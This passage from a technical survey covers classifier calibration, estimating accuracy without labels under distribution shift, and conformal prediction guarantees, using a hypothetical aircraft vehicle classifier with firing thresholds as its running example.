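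This is compatible with the benefit that Roschewitz and colleagues found in foundation models. They compared large-scale pretraining with no pretraining and retrained the whole network for each task, whereas Lehmann and colleagues mainly compared two kinds of pretraining and did not retrain the encoders. Still, training a model on aerial images is no reason to expect it to be well calibrated on them.

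Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles compensated for the damage. Replacing the small classifier with a Gaussian process, which represents uncertainty over many possible functions, roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. Abstaining on low-confidence answers did not solve the problem either, because many wrong answers had high confidence. All the cloud and noise was simulated, so the exact figures may not hold on a real aircraft.

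### Language and vision-language models

Engineers can read a large language model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer, or a user can ask it to state its confidence as a percentage. For these models, a change of conditions often means harder questions, a new subject or another language.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) tested 11 models and found them overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. Such a model can look well calibrated on a test with a balance of easy and hard questions, then become overconfident when its users ask harder ones. The most accurate model is not always the best calibrated, as *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found when it asked 15 leading models to state their confidence.

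An extreme case comes from research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and to give a probability for each. Removing problems that were unclear or already solved left 87. The model's average probability was 62%, but it solved nine problems (10%), and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.51. Assigning 50% to every problem would have produced a better Brier score.

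The probabilities were still useful for ranking problems. When a solved problem was compared with an unsolved one, the solved one had the higher probability about 71% of the time. The model solved four of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and five of the other 70. A mathematician could use that ranking to decide where to spend computing time, but a rule that acts whenever the stated chance is at least 75% would have been wrong 13 times out of 17. The test probably exaggerates the model's general overconfidence, because problems it overrated were more likely to make the list. It also measures forecasts made before the model attempted each problem, not confidence in a finished answer.

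Engineers can reduce the calibration error of language models under some shifts. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compares ways of adjusting a model's confidence using agreement between its answers. When the language of the questions changed, the paper's preferred method had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.08, against 0.14 for raw word probabilities. A closely related method calibrated well on familiar data but did worse than the raw probabilities when the researchers moved it between sets of mathematics problems.

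Fine-tuning can also disturb a model's calibration. CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, classifies a picture by comparing it with written class names, so it can handle classes without labelled examples of them. Engineers often improve it by "prompt tuning", which adjusts the text input using labelled pictures of some classes. According to *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026), this makes CLIP underconfident on those classes and overconfident on new ones. One temperature cannot fix both errors, because it would have to raise confidence on the tuned classes and lower it on the new ones. Other methods adapt CLIP to unlabelled pictures while it is in use. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) tested these on four natural variations of ImageNet and found that ECE was lowest after restoring CLIP's average uncertainty to its level before adaptation.

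### What ensembles and Bayesian methods add

Many different settings of a network's weights fit the training data about equally well. They agree on inputs like the training examples but may disagree elsewhere, and ordinary training keeps only one of them. Bayesian methods treat the weights as uncertain and average the predictions of all plausible settings:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

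θ is the network's weights, D is the training data, and p(θ | D) is the probability of those weights given the data. Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network. Dropout and variational inference approximate it by sampling, and an ensemble does something similar with a few separately trained networks.

Suppose five networks classify an image of a truck in fog and give "military" probabilities of 99%, 99%, 95%, 40% and 30%. The average is 73%, too low for a cautious firing rule with a 90% threshold, although three of the networks would have met that threshold on their own. Temperature scaling cannot account for this disagreement because it uses only one network's scores. An ensemble can adjust its confidence for each input, without anyone knowing the field accuracy in advance.

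This works only if the networks disagree when they are wrong. Random starting points lead to different predictions where the training data leaves the answer open, but all five networks learn from the same images and labels. They may all label the unfamiliar combine harvester "military" with 99% confidence, which makes their average 99% too. A mistake in the training labels, or a pattern that held only in the training region, affects every network similarly. Computing the Bayesian integral exactly would not remove such an error, because every plausible setting of the weights has to fit the same misleading data.

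Ovadia and colleagues found errors of this kind in a test on bacterial DNA. They trained networks to recognise ten classes of bacteria, then mixed in sequences from 60 other classes. The best method was an ensemble, which averaged the predictions of ten networks, but fewer than 65% of the answers it gave with at least 90% confidence were right. An average that high requires at least nine of the ten networks to give the same class a probability of 50% or more, so nearly all the networks agreed even on the wrong answers. Many of these errors presumably occurred because the right class was not among the options.

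The variety of an ensemble's members matters as well as their number. Roschewitz and colleagues drew their trios at random from a pool of networks that had different designs or were built on different foundation models. Lehmann and colleagues trained five small classifiers on the features of a single fixed encoder, so if cloud removed the information from those features, all five classifiers lost it. The greater variety in the trios probably explains part of the difference in results. Members with different sensors or training data would share fewer mistakes, but engineers would still have to measure how often they fail together.

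### Averages over the shifts tested

ECE is an average over all answers, so it can hide large errors among the most confident ones, which are the only ones a firing rule uses. A system might give perfectly calibrated confidence for 950 of 1,000 vehicles and 99% confidence for the other 50, but be right about only 30 of those 50. Its ECE would be 0.05 × 0.39, or about 0.02, which is lower than any figure in the 2019 table. Yet if the rule required 99% confidence and only those 50 vehicles reached it, two in five of the permitted strikes would be mistakes. To support such a rule, engineers need to report the error in that confidence band separately, with enough labelled examples to measure it.

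The experiments also average over conditions that researchers chose. The 16 corruptions in the 2019 benchmark are not a random sample of the conditions a camera will encounter, so a low average error over them does not limit the error under a different corruption. Good results on clean data are an even weaker guide. Lehmann and colleagues ranked their encoders by ECE on clean images, under medium cloud and under complete cloud, then measured how well the rankings agreed, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The agreement was 0.07 between clean images and medium cloud, and 0.72 between medium and complete cloud. A designer who expects bad weather can therefore learn much more about calibration from labelled images with some cloud than from any number of clear ones.

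## Can a system work out its own accuracy from unlabelled field data?

A system can estimate its accuracy from unlabelled field data, sometimes very closely, but only under an assumption about how conditions have changed. For example, an aircraft over a new region may photograph thousands of vehicles whose true types are unknown. The photographs still show which inputs have become common and how the classifier responds to them. To estimate accuracy from this, engineers must assume something about how the field relates to "home", the conditions in which they collected their labelled data.

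### Different worlds, identical inputs

Suppose the vehicle classifier answers "military" if a vehicle has tracks and "civilian" if it has wheels. At home, half the vehicles are military. Tracks appear on 90% of the military vehicles and on 20% of the civilian ones, such as excavators. Of 100 vehicles at home, 10 are civilian vehicles with tracks and 5 are military vehicles without them, so the classifier is wrong 15% of the time.

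In the field, 34% of vehicles have tracks, compared with 55% at home. Label shift would explain this if military vehicles have become rarer but each kind of vehicle looks the same as before. The military share q would then satisfy 0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.34, which gives q = 0.2. Of 100 field vehicles, 18 would be military with tracks, 16 civilian with tracks and 2 military without tracks. The classifier would label the 34 tracked vehicles "military" and be wrong about 16 of them (47%). It would also miss the 2 military vehicles without tracks, so its total error would be 18%.

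Covariate shift would explain the 34% equally well. Under covariate shift, the probability that a tracked vehicle is military is the same as it was at home, 82% (45 out of 55), and the probability that a wheeled vehicle is military is still 11% (5 out of 45). Only 18% of the "military" calls are then wrong, and the total error is 0.34 × 0.18 + 0.66 × 0.11, or about 13.5%.

The traffic may also be half military, as it was at home, with some crews hiding their tracks under nets. If civilian vehicles look the same as before, 10 of every 100 vehicles are civilian with visible tracks. The other 24 with visible tracks are military, and the classifier misses the remaining 26 military vehicles.

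| What changed in the field | Vehicles with visible tracks | Military share | Wrong "military" calls | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class frequencies (label shift) | 34% | 20% | 47% | 18% |
| Mix of inputs (covariate shift) | 34% | 35% | 18% | 13.5% |
| Military vehicles hide their tracks | 34% | 50% | 29% | 36% |

With more photographs, an engineer could estimate the 34% more precisely but still couldn't tell which row applies. Suppose a commander allows the aircraft to fire only while fewer than one in five "military" calls are wrong. The system meets that condition under covariate shift but not in the other two cases.

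As with the swapped cats and dogs, any rule that uses only the field inputs and the stored home data must give the same output in all three worlds, so its error estimate can be right in at most one of them. A more complex rule, or a second network trained to estimate the first network's error, has the same limitation. The argument also applies to systems that return a set of possible answers.

Inputs can sometimes rule out an explanation. If only 10% of field vehicles had tracks, label shift alone could not be the cause, because 20% would have tracks even if every vehicle were civilian. But whenever label shift fits the inputs, covariate shift fits them too, because it allows any mix of familiar inputs. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the type of shift as generally difficult or impossible to identify from unlabelled data.

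### The theorems behind the example

The argument comes from research on domain adaptation, in which a learner receives labelled home examples and unlabelled field inputs and must produce a classifier that works in the field. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) constructs pairs of worlds that no such learner can tell apart. In one pair, the home inputs are the odd-numbered points on a finely divided line, all labelled 0, and the field inputs are the even-numbered points. The even-numbered points are all labelled 1 in one world and 0 in the other.

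The learner receives the same data in both worlds. Every answer it gives about an even point is right in one world and wrong in the other, so its two error rates add up to 100%, and at least one is 50% or more. Covariate shift holds in both worlds because no point occurs both at home and in the field, so no point changes its label. The home and field inputs are also distributed very similarly, because any stretch of the line contains about as many odd points as even.

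Ben-David and colleagues examined three assumptions that researchers often make: that home and field inputs have similar distributions, that some classifier of the kind being considered is accurate in both settings, and that covariate shift holds. The first two assumptions together are enough for successful learning, but covariate shift cannot replace either of them.

This matches an error bound that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, had introduced in 2006. For every classifier h in a chosen class,

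field error of h ≤ home error of h + d + λ

Here d measures how much the home and field input distributions differ, as far as classifiers in that class can detect. Engineers can estimate it without labels. The term λ is the lowest sum of home and field error that any single classifier in the class achieves. Calculating λ requires field labels, so engineers without them have to assume it is small.

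In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) asked when it is possible to estimate a given classifier's accuracy in the field. They assumed complete knowledge of the home distribution p_s(x, y) and of the distribution of field inputs p_t(x), as if data were unlimited. A quantity is identifiable if this knowledge and the assumptions about the shift together allow only one value for it. Their Proposition 1 states that, without assumptions about the classifier, its field accuracy is identifiable if and only if p_t(y | x), the probability of each label given a field input, is identifiable.

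Anyone who knows p_t(y | x) can calculate the classifier's error rate by averaging its chance of error over the field inputs. Conversely, suppose that two versions of p_t(y | x), A and B, both fit the available information for a problem with labels 0 and 1. Take a classifier that answers 0 wherever A gives label 1 a higher probability than B does, and 1 wherever A gives it a lower probability. This classifier has a higher error rate under A than under B, so the available information does not determine its accuracy. Since p_t(y | x) also determines the best possible classifier, identifying accuracy is in general as hard as identifying that classifier.

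It follows directly that, without assumptions about the classifier, no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift (their Corollary 1). A method that gives 13.5% for the tracked vehicles is right under covariate shift and wrong under label shift. Garg and colleagues illustrate the corollary with inputs drawn from two bell curves, one for each class. One case in which the errors differ is enough for the corollary, but they state that the two kinds of shift lead to different errors for every classifier, which is too strong. If tracks appeared on 90% of military vehicles and 10% of civilian ones, the error would be 10% under either kind of shift. The errors also match in the bell-curve example if the classes are equally common before the shift and the classifier's cut-off lies midway between the curves.

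Garg and colleagues list covariate shift among the assumptions that make accuracy identifiable, as long as every field input can also occur in the training distribution. Ben-David and colleagues found the same assumption nearly useless. The findings differ because Garg and colleagues assume complete knowledge of the training distribution, while a real learner has only a finite sample. Two photographs of different scenes almost never match pixel for pixel, so knowing that each exact image keeps its label probabilities does not help unless we also assume that similar images have similar labels.

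### Reweighting errors when the kind of shift is known

Engineers who know the kind of shift can often estimate field accuracy by importance weighting. They weight each labelled home example so that the home data resemble the field data, then add up the weighted errors. Under covariate shift, the weight of an example is the frequency of its input in the field divided by its frequency at home, p_t(x) / p_s(x). Under label shift, the weight is the same ratio for the example's class, p_t(y) / p_s(y).

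At home, the classifier's 15% error consists of 10% from civilian vehicles with tracks and 5% from military vehicles without them. Under covariate shift, tracked vehicles get a weight of 0.34/0.55, or 0.62, and wheeled ones get 0.66/0.45, or 1.47. The weighted error is 10% × 0.62 + 5% × 1.47, or 13.5%. Under label shift, civilian vehicles get a weight of 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and military ones get 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. The weighted error is 10% × 1.6 + 5% × 0.4, or 18%.

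Solving an equation gave the field share of military vehicles from the inputs alone. This works because tracks are more common on military vehicles than on civilian ones. If both kinds had tracks equally often, the equation would have no unique solution. For several classes, Garg and colleagues give the corresponding condition that no class's inputs look like a mixture of the others'. Statisticians are still improving these estimates. *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025), for instance, starts from a rough guess of the ratio between field and home labels and refines it in two further stages.

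Even with the right assumption, a small sample can make the estimate imprecise. If the 34% comes from 100 vehicles, its 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points. Under label shift, the total error barely changes across that margin, but the share of "military" calls that are wrong could be anywhere from about 31% to 75%.

Rare conditions make the problem worse. Suppose 10 of 1,000 home images show fog, while half of the field images do. Each foggy home image then has a weight of 50, so one more mistake among those ten raises the estimated error by 5 percentage points. If no home image shows fog, there are no foggy images to reweight. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes both problems, large variance and missing coverage, and adds that the second is typical of the high-dimensional data modern systems use.

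Reweighting can also raise the field error when engineers use it to train a new classifier. In an example from Ben-David and colleagues, with numbers filled in, the home inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Those between 0.7 and 0.9 have label 0 and the rest have label 1. The field inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1, and the classifier must output 1 below a cut-off and 0 above it. Ordinary training puts the cut-off at 0.7, which gives every field input the label 0. Reweighted training uses only the home examples above 0.9, so it puts the cut-off at 1 and gives every field input the label 1. This reduces the field error from 100% to zero if inputs above 0.9 still have label 1, but raises it from zero to 100% if their labels have flipped to 0.

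Most methods for estimating accuracy without labels assume that p(y | x) stays the same, according to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026). This assumption is reasonable when a factory changes the mix of parts on a line and each kind of part keeps its appearance and label, but less so when an opponent can change what military vehicles look like.

### Estimates from the classifier's own outputs

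A simpler method is to average the classifier's confidence over the field inputs and use the result as an estimate of its accuracy. Suppose the vehicle classifier is calibrated at home, with 82% confidence for tracked vehicles and 89% for wheeled ones. Its average confidence in the field is 86.5%, so the estimated error is 13.5%, the same as the estimate under covariate shift. Averaging a calibrated classifier's confidence therefore amounts to assuming covariate shift. If the classifier is poorly calibrated, the estimate can be wrong even when that assumption holds.

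Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which does not need the confidence values to be accurate. Engineers use labelled home data to choose a confidence threshold so that the share of answers with confidence below it equals the home error rate. They then estimate the field error as the share of field answers below the same threshold. For example, if a classifier is wrong on 80 of 1,000 home images, they set the threshold just above the 80th lowest confidence. If 210 of 1,000 field images then fall below it, ATC estimates an error of 21%.

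The 80 home images below the threshold need not be the 80 that the classifier got wrong. Some right answers fall below it and an equal number of wrong answers lie above it, so an aircraft cannot use the threshold to test whether a particular answer is right. The field estimate is accurate if these two kinds of mistake also cancel out in the field.

Engineers can also take two networks from an ensemble and use the share of field inputs on which they disagree as the estimated error. With two classes, the networks disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. If each is wrong on 20% of inputs and both are wrong together on 10%, they disagree on 20%, which matches the true error rate of each. If they are wrong together on 18%, they disagree on only 4%. The estimate is exact when half of each network's errors are shared, and too low when more than half are.

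Garg and colleagues compared these methods on image and text collections whose true labels they knew, after applying temperature scaling on home data. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. The ATC figures are for the version that scores an answer by how concentrated its probabilities are across the classes.

| Shift | Average confidence | Disagreement | ATC |
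|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural changes | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, artificial corruption | 11.9 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Satellite images, natural changes | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews, natural changes | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things, familiar subgroups | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subgroups | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Non-living things, new subgroups | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

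They report that ATC was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods overall. Its error of 2.7 points on satellite images is small enough for the estimate to help an engineer decide whether a classifier needs retraining. The last two rows are the most worrying for the armed aircraft. In those tests, the classes stayed the same but their members came from subgroups absent from the training data, much as a new model of truck still belongs to the class of civilian vehicles. ATC was again the best method, but its accuracy estimates were off by 11 and 18 points on average.

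Labelled examples of other shifts do not fully solve this problem. Garg and colleagues used labelled data from shifts within the familiar subgroups to learn how falls in average confidence relate to falls in accuracy. Applying that relationship to new subgroups of living things reduced the average gap from 24.4 points to 13.3. In the same comparison, ATC had a gap of 10.2 points without any labelled data from shifted conditions.

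Garg and colleagues also proved that ATC works in a simplified setting. Each input has one feature that always indicates the right class and another that only tends to, and the classifier relies on both. If the second feature's association with the class changes in the field, ATC still estimates accuracy correctly, given enough data. But if the reliable feature covers a narrower range than in the original data, with its strongest values missing, ATC can overestimate accuracy. They acknowledge that their own corollary implies ATC must fail under some shifts.

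### A radar test in changing seas

A radar that looks for targets on the sea also receives reflections from waves, called clutter, which change with the weather. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026), Zang, Lin and colleagues used 71 groups of measurements that a coastal radar recorded over three days in 2022, with a simulated target added. They trained each of eight detectors on one group, then estimated its error on the other 70 without using the labels.

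The confidence-based methods did badly when a detector made many mistakes, because its confidence stayed high. In the two-class task, estimates of the error rate were off by an average of 32 percentage points using average confidence and 27 using ATC. These averages weight low and high error rates equally so that the many easy cases don't hide the difficult ones. ATC's good results on photographs evidently do not guarantee good results on another sensor.

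Zang and colleagues proposed a method based on optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another as efficiently as possible. They assume that each class is as common in the field as at home. The method takes a set of labels in the home proportions and pairs them with the detector's output probabilities to minimize the total mismatch. The average mismatch is the estimated error. This estimate was off by 3.8 points in the two-class task, and by 2.2 when they added a threshold similar to ATC's. With five classes, the two versions were off by 9.5 and 6.2 points, compared with 31 or more for the confidence-based methods.

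The assumption probably suited these data, since the radar covered the same stretch of sea, with the same two buoys, throughout. It also puts a useful lower bound on the error for the tracked vehicles. If half of them are still military but the classifier labels only 34% "military", then at least 16% of all the vehicles are military ones it has misclassified, so its total error is at least 16%. The optimal transport estimate is 26%. If crews are hiding their tracks, the true error is 36%, and this estimate is closer to it than the others are. But it is 8 points too high under label shift and about 12 points too high under covariate shift.

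### Learning with the option to refuse

The estimates above come without a guarantee for the shift that actually occurs. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, studied learners that either provide a guarantee or refuse to. Such a learner receives labelled home examples and a batch of unlabelled field inputs. It then either rejects or accepts and outputs a classifier. In the basic version, one unknown function from a chosen class gives the correct labels both at home and in the field. The learner must meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

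- Soundness: if it accepts, the classifier's field error is at most ε.
- Completeness: if the field inputs have the same distribution as the home inputs, it accepts.

The definition puts no restriction on the field inputs. Suppose military engines run hotter than civilian ones, and the same temperature cut-off separates the two everywhere. In the home data, every civilian engine reads below 3.9 and every military one above 4.1, so the true cut-off lies between those numbers. If the learner chooses 4, it can misclassify a field vehicle only when the engine reads between 3.9 and 4.1. If 1% of field readings fall in that range, its field error is at most about 1%, allowing for sampling error, but if 30% do, the learner rejects.

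Because this example assumes a single cut-off, worlds with the same inputs can have different labels only for readings inside the gap, and the learner can count those readings without labels. Under the same assumption, the learner will confidently call an engine that reads 24, far hotter than any at home, "military", and it will be correct if the assumption is true. If that engine belongs to an unknown kind of civilian vehicle, the assumption is false and the certificate does not apply.

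Inputs with many dimensions require more elaborate tests. One method from Klivans and colleagues compares the moments of the home and field inputs up to some degree k. Moments are averages of the input numbers, their squares, their products and so on. If any moment differs too much between home and field, the learner rejects. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree k to the home data and uses the polynomial's sign as the classifier. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so if enough moments match, two polynomials that are close at home are also close in the field. The method works for functions that lie between two polynomials of degree k that are close together on average.

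If no classifier in the chosen class is perfect in both settings, the guarantee weakens to a constant multiple of λ, plus ε, where λ is again the lowest sum of home and field error. Klivans and colleagues prove that no learner of this kind can avoid a dependence on λ. If every label flips while the inputs stay the same, the completeness condition requires the learner to accept, but λ is 100%, so the guarantee is still true but allows any field error.

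The time needed for learning depends heavily on the class of functions. Klivans and colleagues give efficient algorithms for halfspaces, which separate two categories with a flat boundary, and for small decision trees, when the home inputs follow certain standard distributions. For some broader classes, including arbitrary convex regions, they prove that the time must grow exponentially with the number of input dimensions. Without shift, the time needed to learn those classes grows exponentially only with roughly the square root of that number.

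*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to neural networks that predict a number. When the learner accepts, its field error is at most the best home error in the class plus λ plus ε. For networks with one hidden layer of smooth units, the running time grows only polynomially if the home inputs are bounded and satisfy a further condition on their spread. The known running times grow much faster for deeper networks. The result also requires limits on the size of the network's weights and labels, including the field labels. The paper proves that some limit on the field labels is necessary.

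These results do not certify a large image classifier that engineers have already trained, because the proof applies only to the classifier that the learner itself produces by fitting polynomials or related functions. The learner may also reject a harmless shift, since the definition guarantees acceptance only when the input distributions are the same. The certificate covers average error over the distribution the batch came from, so, like a low ECE, it can hide a high error rate in a small group of inputs.

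Klivans and colleagues also discuss PQ learning, a stricter model in which the learner abstains on individual inputs instead of rejecting a whole batch. It must be accurate on the field inputs it answers and still answer most inputs like those in its training data. This is closer to what a firing rule needs, but the known methods require solving learning problems that researchers believe are computationally hard even for simple function classes.

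### When a few labels are enough

Better theory can reduce the number of field labels that engineers need. Ben-David and Urner proved in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, even under very strong assumptions, the total number of examples required can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. In some of those settings, though, nearly all the examples can be unlabelled field inputs, which are easy to collect, and the number of labelled home examples need not grow.

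*Beyond Discrepancy* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) studies how much data a learner needs when some way of representing the inputs is known to work both at home and in the field, but it is not known which one. Suppose military vehicles at home have hot engines and civilian ones have cool engines, and that either engine heat or tracks will remain a reliable cue in the field. If tracks don't separate the two kinds of vehicle at home, the home data are enough to choose heat.

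If both cues work at home, unlabelled field images may be enough to choose between them. Engine heat readings in the field might all lie far from any reading at home, while tracks and wheels look the same as they did at home. Under the assumptions of Bhattacharjee and colleagues, field inputs must lie close to home inputs on the reliable cue, so the learner can rule out heat and use tracks.

But the field might instead contain hot vehicles with wheels and cool vehicles with tracks. Heat and tracks each look familiar on their own, yet they give opposite answers for every vehicle, and no number of unlabelled images will show which is right. The learner needs field labels, but only enough to choose between two classifiers. In this idealised case, one vehicle identified by a ground observer is enough, whereas showing directly that the error rate was below 1% took 300 identified vehicles.

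## What does conformal prediction guarantee, and when does the guarantee lapse?

Conformal prediction turns the output of any classifier into a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the true one. Vladimir Vovk and his colleagues developed it in the 1990s. The guarantee holds for small samples and requires no assumptions about the classifier, but it lapses under distribution shift because new inputs must come from the same conditions as the labelled examples used to set it up. How far the guaranteed rate can fall, and what it takes to restore it, depends on what engineers know about the shift.

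### From scores to a set of answers

The usual version, split conformal prediction, needs a calibration set of labelled examples that engineers kept out of the training. The textbook by Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, gives it as an algorithm with four steps. Here they are for the vehicle classifier, with 99 calibration vehicles and a target of 90%:

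1. Train the classifier and choose a score that measures how badly a label fits an image. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability the classifier gives to the label.
2. Compute the score of the true label for each of the 99 calibration vehicles.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. Multiply the target by n + 1, where n is the number of scores, and round up to get the position of the threshold. Here 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score.
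4. For a new vehicle, return every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.70, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 30%. If the classifier gives a new vehicle an 88% probability of being "military" and 12% of being "civilian", the set contains only "military". At 55% and 45%, it contains both labels. When the answer is a number instead of a label, the score is usually the distance between the predicted and true numbers, and the set is an interval around the prediction.

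Coverage, the probability that the set contains the true label, is 90% here. If the new vehicle and the 99 calibration vehicles come from the same conditions, the score of the new vehicle's true label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all 100 scores are sorted (ignoring ties). The set misses the true label only if this score is above the 90th smallest calibration score, which means it is in one of the places from 91 to 100, and the chance of that is 10 in 100.

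For any error level α, the same argument gives coverage of at least 1 − α and, without ties, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). If the calibration set is too small, the position in step 3 is larger than n, so the threshold is infinite and the prediction set contains every label. A finite threshold requires at least 9 calibration examples for a 90% target and at least 99 for a 99% target.

The argument depends on exchangeability, which means that reordering the examples, including the new one, leaves their joint probability unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Cards dealt from a shuffled pack are also exchangeable, although they are not independent. Exchangeability fails if the calibration images show vehicles in clear weather and the aircraft then flies into fog. True labels now tend to have higher scores, so the new score is more likely to land near the top of the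 list. If 30% of the scores in fog are above the threshold, coverage is 70%, while the aircraft still reports 90%.

### Coverage is an average

Even without a shift, the guarantee applies to average coverage over all inputs. If one vehicle in 20 is military and the prediction sets always omit the true label for those vehicles, coverage is still above 90% as long as the sets contain the true label for 95% of civilian vehicles. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a model has memorised 90% of a population and learned nothing that applies to the other 10%. Its sets can reach 90% coverage by including the right answer only for the people it has memorised.

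Coverage also doesn't measure how often single-label sets are right, and a firing rule would act only on those. Suppose a classifier ignores the image and picks a probability for "military" at random between 0% and 100%. The true label's score is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and with a large calibration set the threshold is about 0.9. About 80% of the sets contain both labels, so they always include the right one. The other 20% contain a single label, which is wrong half the time. Coverage is 90%, as guaranteed, but an aircraft that fired whenever the set contained only "military" would be firing at random.

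The 90% coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration vehicles, the coverage from a particular set typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points.

If the inputs vary continuously and nothing is known about their distribution, a method that predicts a number can achieve the ideal of 90% coverage for every possible input only by returning intervals of infinite average length. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) cites proofs of this result.

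Conformal prediction can guarantee coverage for each class, such as military and civilian vehicles, if engineers set each class's threshold using only that class's calibration scores. This requires exchangeability only within each class, so the thresholds remain valid under label shift.

### How much coverage a shift can remove

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) bounds the loss of coverage without assuming anything about the data. It measures shifts by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. An event here can involve both the image and the true label, such as "a civilian vehicle with tracks". The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common.

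Their proof asks how much the joint distribution of all the examples changes when the new example swaps places with one of the calibration examples. If the examples are independent, each swap affects two places, so the bound contains a factor of 2:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − 2 × (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / (n + 1)

Here dᵢ is the distance between the distribution of calibration example i and that of the new example. With 99 calibration examples, each at a distance of 0.05, the last term is 2 × 99 × 0.05 / 100, or 0.099. Coverage may then fall from 90% to about 80%.

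That figure holds even if each calibration example comes from a different distribution, as might happen if conditions changed throughout data collection. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) shows that if the examples all come from one home distribution, the loss is at most the distance itself. A distance of 0.05 means that home and field examples can be paired so that 95% of the pairs match exactly. At worst, the remaining 5% change from covered to missed, and coverage falls from 90% to 85%.

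The possible loss of coverage is the same at every target, so it matters most when the target is high. At a 99% target, the same distance can raise the miss rate from 1% to 6%. Barber and colleagues acknowledge this and, under stronger assumptions, also give a bound that multiplies the error rate instead of adding to it.

A shift can leave coverage unchanged or increase it. Barber and colleagues proved a stronger version of their bound that uses only the distance between distributions of scores. If the deployment images have sand where the calibration images had grass, the images are very different, but a classifier that ignores the background gives the same scores and loses no coverage. Coverage rises if the shift makes the true labels easier to predict and falls if it makes them harder, and without further assumptions nobody can know in advance which will happen.

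Engineers need field labels to calculate either distance, because the score that matters is that of the true label, which they can't identify from unlabelled images. The distance between home and field images alone can be far too small. For example, suppose every prediction set contains one label and 90% of the sets are right. If all the cats became dogs and the pictures stayed the same, that distance would be zero, but coverage would fall to 10%.

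Correia and Louizos derived a bound on the average loss of coverage, taken over all possible coverage targets, that needs no field labels. The classifier scores every label, so the unknown true label's score must lie between the lowest and highest scores. They warn that the bound can be loose. For example, when a two-class classifier is 95% confident, the true label's score is either 0.05 or 0.95, so the possible scores span almost the whole range from 0 to 1. They found the bound more useful for guiding the reweighting of calibration data than for measuring the loss.

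### Drift in the electricity data

Barber and colleagues tested their ideas on electricity data from two Australian states, recorded every 30 minutes for two and a half years in the late 1990s. The task was to use the price and demand in each state to predict how much electricity passed between them. They kept only the hours from 9 a.m. to noon to avoid daily fluctuations, which left 3,444 time points. They used full conformal prediction, which refits the model with each candidate answer instead of setting calibration data aside. For each prediction, the method had access to the true answers for all earlier time points.

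At a 90% target, the ordinary method's coverage was 85.2% on average. Shuffling the same data into a random order, which makes them exchangeable, raised coverage to 89.9%. In the original order, coverage was much lower than average for a long stretch in the middle of the period, because the flow between the states had become harder to predict.

To correct for this, they gave recent data more weight. Each step back in time multiplied a data point's weight by 0.99, and the threshold became a weighted quantile of the scores. This raised coverage to 89.0% and made the intervals about 7% wider. When they also used these weights to fit the model, coverage was 89.3% and the intervals were about 7% narrower than with the unweighted method, because the model was more accurate.

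Such weights suit slow drift. If the distance between the present and the past grows by 0.0001 per step, the bound limits the coverage loss to 2 percentage points. After a sudden change, it limits the loss to 0.99ᵏ, where k is the number of steps since the change. That is 61 points after 50 steps and 5 points after 300. Low weights also leave less data for setting the threshold. If every past example has zero weight, no coverage is lost, but the interval contains every possible number.

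Weighting helped less when no true answers came from the new conditions. In another experiment, Barber and colleagues predicted how the Democratic vote changed in each American county between the 2016 and 2020 presidential elections. They used 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone to predict the other 1,957. Ordinary conformal prediction had 74.3% coverage. Giving more weight to counties with similar populations in 2016 raised coverage to 82.0%, and also weighting the model fitting raised it to 84.0%, still short of 90%.

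### Repairs that need to know something about the shift

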